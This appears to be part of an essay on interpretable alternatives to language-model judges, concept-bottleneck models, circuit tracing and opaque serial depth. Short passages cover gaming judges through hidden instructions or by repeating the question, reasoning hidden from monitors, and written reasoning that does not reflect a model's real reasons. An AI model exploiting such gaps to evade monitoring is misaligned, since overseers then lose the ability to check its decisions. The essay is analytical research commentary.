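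Anyone can follow these steps, but none of them contains any information about Australia. The function measures whether a reply stays on topic, which helps when one of two long replies has wandered but not when the choice is between Canberra and Sydney. Other functions in the same system count list items and headings, or divide the number of different words by the total number of words. Such programs can judge well only to the extent that good replies tend to have the features they measure.

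### Agreement with people and with GPT-4

Huang and colleagues compared the 2026 version with 22 language models on five datasets of paired replies. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the dataset's labels. Guessing would give 50%.

| Dataset | Who labelled the test pairs | Programs | GPT-5 | Best language model | Gap to best (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
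| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 81.1 | 95.1 | 98.0 | 17 |
| PandaLM | People | 70.4 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 12 |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 88.8 | 96.4 | 98.6 | 10 |
| Preference-700K | People and language models | 67.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 6 |
| MultiPref | People | 72.2 | 68.4 | 76.7 | 4 |

The gap is smallest on the two datasets where even the best model often disagrees with the labels, as Rudin's argument predicts. This is partly because a best score of 77% leaves less room for a gap than one of 98%. The gap also depends on how the data was labelled. GPT-4 labelled JudgeLM and Prometheus, and other language models may share its biases, which would exaggerate their lead over the programs. On MultiPref, where the labels are majority votes of four people, the programs did better than GPT-5.

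Over all the pairs, the programs agreed with 78.1% of the labels. Huang and colleagues compare this with GPT-5's 85.7%, but the best result was 87.8%, from Qwen2.5-14B, which runs on a single graphics card. The programs did about as well as the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. So on these datasets the practical claim holds, and the opaque model doesn't need to be large.

The programs' main advantages were speed and cost. They judged about 440 pairs per second, compared with 9 for Qwen2.5-14B and one every ten seconds for GPT-5. Using Claude to write 80 programs cost about $7, whereas using GPT-4 to label 20,000 pairs would cost an estimated $300 to $360.

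Programs and a language model can also split the judging. When Huang and colleagues sent the 42% of pairs on which the programs were least certain to OLMo-3-7B, a fairly small language model, accuracy was 82.2%, slightly higher than the model's 81.6% on its own. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell as they left more pairs to the programs.

A harder test uses pairs in which the worse reply looks good. Huang and colleagues trained a small language model on the programs' verdicts and tested it on RewardBench, a standard collection of paired replies. In one group of pairs, the wrong reply answers a similar but different instruction. After training on the programs' verdicts on pairs from Prometheus, the model chose the right reply in 15% of this group, compared with 40% after training on GPT-4's labels. With pairs from JudgeLM, the programs' verdicts led to the better result, 45% compared with 35%.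 All four results are worse than guessing, so training on GPT-4's labels also led the model to choose replies that merely looked right over correct ones.

### Programs by newer models

Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn written criteria, such as "cogency", into Python. They compared the programs with GPT-5.5 judging the same pairs directly:

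| Dataset | Pairs | Best programs | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArgQuality (arguments) | 94 | 91% | 90% |
| HelpSteer (general replies) | 300 | 75% | 79% |
| HealthBench (medical replies) | 255 | 53% | 64% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the programs do, because each is the best of nine versions, and one point on ArgQuality represents only about one pair. Still, the programs did much better on arguments than on medical advice, where even the best did little better than guessing on HealthBench. GPT-5.5's program for arguments consists largely of lists of words that can count in an argument's favour, such as "because" and "according to", or against it, such as "everyone" and "obviously". Good arguments may well contain more words of the first kind. Good medical advice probably has no such vocabulary, since one wrong dose can make an otherwise well-written reply bad.

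### Judges with the neural parts removed

Some programmatic judges consist of a few readable lines of code around an opaque component that makes the semantic judgement. In the 2025 version of PAJAMA, GPT-4o could use any software library in the programs it wrote. Some of these programs measure relevance with an embedding model, a neural network that turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Others check facts or detect hate speech with a fine-tuned version of BERT, an older language model.

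The 2026 version bans such libraries, so its programs use only ordinary operations on text and numbers. They are more accurate than the 2025 programs, but a stronger model wrote them. The closest to a fair comparison uses programs written by the same model. Programs that GPT-4o wrote under the ban agreed with 72.8% of JudgeLM's labels, the same figure that Huang and colleagues reported in 2025, when neural parts were allowed. The match may be a coincidence, since the 2025 figure is for a language model trained on the programs' verdicts. In another experiment, adding embeddings to readable programs that grade search results slightly reduced their agreement with human assessors. Neither result suggests that the programs' accuracy came mainly from the neural parts.

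A language model still wrote every one of these programs, and whatever they contain about meaning came from it.

### Writing the answer into the program

The newest comparison is *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, November 2026), which tests programs on grading how well a passage answers a search query. For each query, Claude Opus 5.5 writes three programs from the official grading guidelines, and the passage's grade is the average of their grades, rounded down. The programs may use word matching and simple statistics, but not neural networks.

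For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program first checks whether a passage mentions the Salvation Army. It then counts the passage as answering the query if a sentence contains both a phrase about founding and the year 1865 or 1878. Finally, it estimates how much of the passage is about something else, because the top grade requires a passage devoted to the question. A fixed formula turns these findings into a grade from 0 to 3.

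The only historical facts in this program are two years, 1865 and 1878. A reader can look them up, find that the organization took its present name in 1878, and delete that year if only 1865 should count. A language model that grades the same passage also relies on information about the founding, but that information is harder to find in its weights.

Agichtein and colleagues measured agreement with human assessors on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On three collections of web-search questions, the programs scored 0.61, 0.48 and 0.65, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.56, 0.50 and 0.64, differences within the margin of error. The programs did worse than Sonnet on a collection of long news articles (0.39 against 0.48) and on one of research papers about COVID-19 (0.51 against 0.68). When Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also received the same 16 human grades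 for each query, Opus's programs scored higher than Sonnet on four web-search collections.

Each program works only for the query it was written for. When Agichtein and colleagues used one program for every query, agreement on the first three collections fell to 0.12, 0.08 and −0.09. A general program cannot store the answer to a particular question, such as the year the Salvation Army was founded.

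A judge can therefore be opaque in how it was built without being opaque in how it runs. Nobody can explain in detail why Opus 5.5 chose those two years and those phrases. But once the program exists, a person can trace each verdict to particular lines, and Opus 5.5 can no longer affect the verdicts. A human programmer's choice of phrases is also hard to explain, and people don't usually call the resulting software opaque for that reason. Termination tools divide the work similarly when a language model proposes a proof and a simple program checks it. However, no program can check whether a list of phrases is complete, so people can only read it and test it on labelled examples.

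These programs count against the strong claim, since on some collections a judge that runs without an opaque component did as well as a recent language model. They count less against the practical claim. A search company may need to grade thousands of passages for one query, and the programs become cheaper than Sonnet 5.5 after about 200 to 350. But a system that answers customers faces a new question almost every time. It would have to call the language model to write a new program for each question, which would put the opaque component back in the running system.

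The amount of code also matters. A typical program has about 70 lines, but the collection of news articles needed 237 programs, or roughly 17,000 lines. Neither Agichtein and colleagues nor Dhole and colleagues tested how well people can read and check such programs.

### Exceptions that the rules miss

One query asks for a definition of cold bridging, the loss of heat through gaps in a building's insulation. A passage explains that anything in a wall that isn't insulation acts as a bridge for heat and cold. The human assessor and Sonnet 5.5 both gave the passage a 2. All three programs searched for phrases such as "thermal bridge", found none, and gave it a 0. Dreyfus expected this kind of difficulty, since people can always explain an idea in words that nobody put on a program's list.

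A reader can find the cause of such a mistake in the code, but correcting it may not improve judgements of other passages. Agichtein and colleagues had Opus 5.5 revise its programs after seeing the programs' errors on 16 graded passages. Errors on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%, but agreement with the human grades on other passages hardly changed. The grades helped much more when Opus 5.5 had them before it started writing the programs, perhaps because it then used them to choose general rules instead of adding exceptions.

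### Faults of language-model judges

Language models also make mistakes. For a query about the name of a baby nurse, Sonnet 5.5 gave a score of 2 to a passage stating that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse". The programs and the human assessor gave it a 0.

Many language-model judges are also sensitive to the order of the replies. Huang and colleagues tested this on pairs of equally good replies. When they swapped the order, OLMo-2-13B changed its verdict in 94% of pairs and Qwen2.5-14B in 40%. Either choice is acceptable, but it should not depend on which reply comes first. The 2026 programs never changed their verdicts, because each program scores one reply at a time. The 2025 programs were consistent in only 86% of pairs, probably because they broke every tie in favour of the second reply.

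A language model's judgement of a text can depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked language models to choose the better of two pieces of code, and changed only the surrounding prompt. Adding distracting material to the prompt lowered the accuracy of a GPT-based judge on one task from 77% to 63%.

A language model's accuracy as a judge also depends on the form of its answers. On ArgQuality, Dhole and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B chose the better argument 65% of the time when it answered yes or no for each criterion, and 90% when it gave scores from 1 to 10. Much of the difference came from ties, which were common with yes/no answers and counted as failures. The 25-point difference is larger than the gap between the programs and the best language model on any of the five datasets above. A poorly configured language model can therefore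 be a worse judge than a readable program.

Programs have biases too. When Huang and colleagues added headings, bullet points and emojis to one of two equally good replies, the programs' verdict changed in 23% of pairs, more often than for any of the nine language models in the test. Some programs gave points for lists and headings, so a coding agent could find and remove the lines of code that did this. The verdict then changed in 14% of pairs, but the decorated reply won slightly more often, in 53% of pairs, up from 49%. Across four such biases, the edited programs chose the biased reply in 36% of pairs on average, compared with 25% for Qwen2.5-14B.

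Most of the language models in these bias tests are small or date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the comparisons uses GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5 as a judge. The newest models may be less biased.

Publishing a judge's code also lets anyone who wants a high score read the rules. Under the word-overlap function, for instance, they would only need to repeat the question. Language-model judges are open to similar tricks, such as instructions hidden in the text they are judging. Agichtein et al. and Dhole et al. both warn that people could exploit readable programs, but neither measured how much this could raise a bad text's score.

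## Can a language model be built from parts people understand?

A programmatic judge runs without a neural network. Researchers have also tried to build networks from parts people can understand, or to translate finished networks into such parts. If this worked, the judge would be decomposable in Lipton's sense, even if it still did billions of calculations. No method can reverse engineer every idealized circuit, but researchers only need to understand the networks they use. So far, most designs make the last steps of a prediction readable but still use an ordinary network to interpret the text.

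### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck* splits a model into two stages. An encoder g takes the input x and gives each concept on a fixed list a value between 0 and 1. A simple rule then computes the output y from those values alone, usually as a weighted sum:

c = g(x)

y = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + b

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design for classifiers in 2020. Training requires labels for the concepts as well as for the final answers.

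Suppose a judge of replies to "What is the capital of Australia?" uses three concepts and accepts a reply if its score is above zero:

score = 2 × (refers to Canberra) − 3 × (names another city as the capital) + 1 × (answers the question) − 1.5

For the reply "the city that parliament moved to in 1927", the encoder might output 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. The score is then 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.8, so the judge accepts the reply. A reader can see that the first concept contributed most to the score, and can test this by setting it to 0, which lowers the score to −1.0.

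This rule is easier to follow than most of the programs in the previous section. But the encoder does the hard part of the task, which is recognizing that the phrase refers to Canberra. If the encoder is an ordinary neural network, nobody can explain in detail why it output 0.9. The bottleneck shows which smaller judgement the verdict depended on, and a person can check that judgement against the reply, but an opaque component still makes that semantic judgement.

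*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such designs, reports that strict bottlenecks also tend to lose accuracy, because the list of concepts leaves out information the task needs. Many designers therefore add a side channel that lets other information reach the output. This recovers accuracy, but nobody has named what passes through the channel.

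### Steerling and its 135,000 concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied the idea to a whole language model. Their company, Guide Labs, trained the roughly 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens of web pages, academic writing, mathematics and code, then on another 150 billion tokens to repair weaknesses. Steerling fills in blocks of 64 blank tokens instead of always writing from left to right. Its bottleneck is between the last layer and the choice of a token.

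Steerling has 33,732 named concepts, such as academic and commercial publishing, and 101,196 more, three quarters of the total, that it develops during training without labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes how people can try to name one of the unlabelled concepts afterwards by looking at the words it makes most likely.

The model gives every possible token a score, which is the sum of three parts:

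score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The model scores a possible next token by multiplying each concept's current value by a fixed weight for that token, then adding the products and a residual. For "Canberra", if "national capitals" has a value of 0.8 and a weight of 2.5, it adds 2.0 to the score. "Australian places", with a value of 0.5 and a weight of 2, adds 1.0. If unnamed concepts add 1.5 and the residual adds 0.5, the total is 5.0.

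The residual is the part of the network's internal state that the concepts do not reproduce, so the three parts always add up exactly, however little the concepts contribute. Madsen and colleagues recognize that an exact sum could still explain nothing, so they train the model to keep the residual small and measure how much of each score comes from concepts. In the example, concepts contribute 4.5 of the 5.0 points, or 90%.

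Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* gives an early figure of over 84%. This rose to 87.6% after the additional training and 89.3% after training to follow instructions, leaving about 11% for the residual. But these figures combine named and unnamed concepts. In the example, the named concepts contribute 60%. If they added only 0.5 points and the unnamed ones added 4.0, the measure would still be 90%, but the readable share would fall to 10%.

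Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the residual altogether from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Each score then came entirely from concepts, but the model performed clearly worse. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, was about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing when the residual was removed.

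### What the concepts cost

The table compares Steerling with open models of similar size. Each figure is an average over several standard tests, and the tests differ between the two columns.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
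| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues write that Steerling is within about 10% of the other models on average, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. This is a fair description of the table's first column, but after instruction training, Steerling is about 20 points behind the three best models. All the models in the comparison appeared by early 2025, so the table doesn't show how a concept bottleneck would affect a current frontier model.

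It's hard to tell from this table how much the concepts worsen performance, because the models also differ in data and computation. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained pairs of smaller models, with between about 10 million and 5 billion parameters, on the same data, with and without a concept module. As training computation increased, the error of the models with concepts fell slightly faster than that of the ordinary ones. This is partly because the fixed list of concepts hampered the smallest models most, taking up 89% of their parameters. The experiment suggests that the loss in performance from using concepts doesn't grow with scale, at least over the range it covered, though Steerling itself used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these runs.

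### When a concept carries more than its name

A concept *leaks* if its value carries information not reflected in its name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The reported contribution of "sports" to a token would be numerically correct, but a reader would not learn that gender had affected the result.

Leakage is possible because concept values are decimals. Suppose designers train the Canberra judge's encoder and rule together. The encoder might learn to output 0.80 for "answers the question" when a reply is right and 0.79 when it is wrong, and the rule might learn to give that concept a weight of 200. The 0.01 difference would then change the score by 2 points. Both values would look reasonable to a reader, but the concept would now encode whether the reply is right.

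Designers can prevent the rule from learning such a code by training it on the correct concept labels instead of the encoder's outputs. But then the rule is not trained on the imperfect values it will receive in use. As a compromise, Steerling's training began with the labels, gradually shifted to using the model's own values about half the time, and dropped the labels entirely in the last phases.

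In a trial with smaller models, Madsen and colleagues removed the labels earlier. The models' language ability did not get worse, but their concepts matched their names much less closely, with an average rating of about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. A model can evidently predict text just as well when its concepts don't match their names, so good performance is not evidence that the names are right.

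The finished Steerling has an average rating of 3.81. A rating of 4 means that a concept's name mostly fits the words that the concept makes most likely. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence against leakage, because the rating depends on which words a concept makes likely, not on what its changing values encode while the model is running. The ratings also came from Mistral-Small, the language model that had named the concepts.

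Another measure, the overlap between the named and unnamed concepts, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training, so the two groups became harder to separate. Madsen and colleagues suggest this may be because questions and answers differ more in their concepts than neighbouring passages of ordinary text do.

### Is the encoder understood?

The concept module contains about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Most of the rest are in an ordinary 32-layer transformer, which computes from the text which concepts apply. Madsen and colleagues write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

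One of their experiments suggests a difference between the encoder and the readable part. At the output, each concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the network's internal space. Madsen and colleagues added that direction to the internal state in earlier layers to see whether the model would start writing about the concept. Before the additional training, about a third of the concepts they tried never became active, however strongly they added the direction. They attribute this to the model never having encountered such additions in training. The result also suggests that a concept's direction at the output does not reliably represent it inside the encoder.

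They then trained the model to respond to these additions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the score for the chosen concept's presence in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the score for writing quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Asking the earlier version for the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality. Editing a concept therefore changes the output, which would be hard to explain if the concepts were only labels, but it is a clumsy way to control the text.

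The labels that taught the encoder also came from neural networks:

1. Mistral-Small attached short tags to 44 million passages.
2. A program grouped similar tags into clusters, and Mistral-Small named each cluster that was coherent enough.
3. After merging near-duplicates, Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller network to recognize the resulting concepts.
4. That network labelled about 11 billion passages, which formed Steerling's training data.

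People checked samples of this work. In one study, nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, but not the concept's name. They rated the words as forming a recognizable concept 55% of the time and as incoherent 17% of the time. In a later round, with 34 concepts, people rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, and names written by other people 3.50. So the names are generally good. Judging whether a concept applies to a particular passage is a separate task, which Steerling learned by imitating another network.

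Some models are designed so that people can read the whole computation. Additive models, which treat each input separately, are one example, but Gao and colleagues describe them as insufficient for complex language tasks. Another is the *Kolmogorov–Arnold network*, which stacks layers of curves that people can plot, so it can represent more complicated functions. It tends to be slow and unstable to train, and it does worse than a standard network as size or the number of inputs grows.

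### Networks with few connections

In an ordinary network, each unit usually draws on every unit in the layer before it, so explaining any one unit involves thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers tried to reduce these dependencies by training small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. In the sparsest of them, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

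They then looked for the smallest set of units that could perform a given task with all other units fixed at their average values. One task was to close a quoted string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. A reader can follow the whole process, including the part that interprets the input, so in this case the encoder is understood too.

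For a task like this, the readable circuit reproduces nearly all of the behaviour, because the researchers stop removing units before performance falls below a set level. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. But the researchers tested only about twenty simple tasks in Python, and for harder ones, such as tracking a variable's type, they could explain the circuit only in part. There is no figure for how much of the model's behaviour as a whole such circuits reproduce.

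The researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This strongly supports the practical claim for this method, although some of the extra computation is needed because computer chips are built for dense multiplication. Matching a quotation mark also concerns the form of a text, not its meaning.

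### Replacing parts of a trained model

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) starts from a trained model. Researchers train a second set of components, called *features*, to imitate the layers that process each token. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognize, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers can then replace the original layers with the features and run the result as a *replacement model*.

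In one study, the largest readable replacement for an 18-layer research model gave the same most likely next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. An organization that used the replacement as a judge would be using a different and much weaker model.

To explain a particular answer, the researchers add back the difference between the original model and the replacement, so that the two agree exactly on that prompt. They then draw a graph of the features that led to the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin. This is a much better explanation than a printout of the multiplications, because a reader can recognize a city, a state and a reason in it. But like Steerling's residual, the correction guarantees an exact match without explaining anything. The graphs also take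 the attention patterns from the original model as given, so they do not show why the model attended to one word and not another. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Madsen and colleagues raise a more general objection to describing a model after training. They cite research in which similar methods found different features when researchers started from different random numbers, and in which features from partly random baselines did as well as fully trained ones on some tests. A feature with a convincing name may therefore not be a unit that the original model uses. The features can still be useful, because researchers can change one and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

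A newer method, the *natural language autoencoder* (2026), describes the model's internal state in ordinary sentences. One network turns the state into text, and another tries to reconstruct the state from the text. A close reconstruction shows that the text contains the information, but the two networks might have developed a private code in which the words do not have their usual meanings. That would be another form of leakage, with sentences in place of concept values. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2026) treats such text as opaque if the networks have been trained very strongly for accurate reconstruction.

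### How far can a model compute out of sight?

A model that writes out its reasoning gives people something to read between its calculations, even if they understand none of the calculations, while a model that reasons entirely in its internal states gives them nothing to read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of this difference, *opaque serial depth*, as the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable intermediate result. If several designs could compute the same function, the measure uses the shallowest one that is not unreasonably large. Without a limit on size, any function would be shallow, because a giant table could store all its answers.

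The measure counts steps that must happen one after another. In each step, any number of operations can happen at once, each combining at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers therefore takes three steps, which leave four sums, then two, then one. In general, adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units, and one output. Each unit in the first layer takes two steps, one to multiply the input by a weight and one to apply a simple rule. Each unit in the second layer takes four steps, one to multiply four numbers by weights, two to add the results, and one to apply the rule. The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

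For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The formula rounds each logarithm up to a whole number. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, processing a text of 4,096 tokens, the depth is about 32 × (48 + 12 + 17), or 2,464, since log₂ 4,096 is 12.

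Suppose this model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it decides whether a refund is fair. Its computation could involve a chain of about 2.5 million steps, but it produces a readable token at least once every 2,464 steps, so its opaque serial depth is still 2,464. If the model passed its internal state directly from each round to the next, as some experimental models do, the depth would be about 2.5 million. Doubling the number of layers doubles the opaque serial depth, while doubling the length of the text adds only one step per layer.

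Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 for the smallest they analysed to 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among open models that reason in text, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The two papers allow different elementary steps, so their figures are not directly comparable. Depth has grown slowly because developers have mostly made models reason for longer in text instead of adding many more layers.

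OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be a partial exception. According to Sheffield and colleagues, its written reasoning is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier OpenAI models, and some reports suggest it runs the same layers more than once for each token. OpenAI's chief scientist has said the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, but they do not know whether depth explains why its reasoning is less useful for monitoring.

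A low depth doesn't make a model's judgement transparent. If a model labels a reply "correct" without writing any reasoning, the entire decision is hidden, even if it takes only 2,464 steps. Developers can also train a model to do in one pass what it used to write out in several sentences, which hides more of the reasoning without changing the depth. Even written reasoning can be misleading, because a model may reach its answer for reasons that do not appear in the text.

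### What counts as readable text?

The depth of a model depends on which intermediate results count as readable, and researchers disagree about that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests. The first is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning by looking only at the intermediate result. The second is based on how the model came to produce that result. If developers trained the model to imitate human writing, and did little to push it in other directions, its words probably have their usual meanings.

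Sheffield and colleagues adopt a permissive version of the test based on training. They count tokens as readable if the model first learned them from human-understandable material and its developers have neither added new kinds of output nor changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Developers can apply this test before they train a model, so it can help them decide what to build. But reasoning that becomes garbled during later training still counts as readable, even if nobody can follow it. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want to detect changes in design, and they recommend measuring legibility separately.

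The two tests can give different results for the same model. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, passes internal states as well as text from one step to the next. Its developers have argued that they can often work out what those states represent, which would count in its favour on the practical test. Sheffield and colleagues count the states as opaque, and doubt that methods for interpreting them will keep working as models grow. They also suspect that when a model revises a whole block of text at each step, people will find the intermediate drafts harder to follow than ordinary reasoning, even though the drafts are readable by their definition.

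One alternative they discuss is to count any sufficiently small output as readable, whatever it means. That would avoid arguments about training, but a model could then reason in invented symbols and still count as shallow. Their own definition also sometimes gives results they don't accept. They regard Kimi-K3's high depth as a real concern, but they treat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high depth as a flaw in the measure, because that depth comes from long chains of calculations that each take very little compute.

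Counting Steerling's named concepts as readable would hardly change its depth. The example above used Steerling's dimensions, so the path from the text to the concepts takes roughly 2,500 steps. Turning the concepts into token scores adds only a few dozen. The residual also provides a path that bypasses the concepts.
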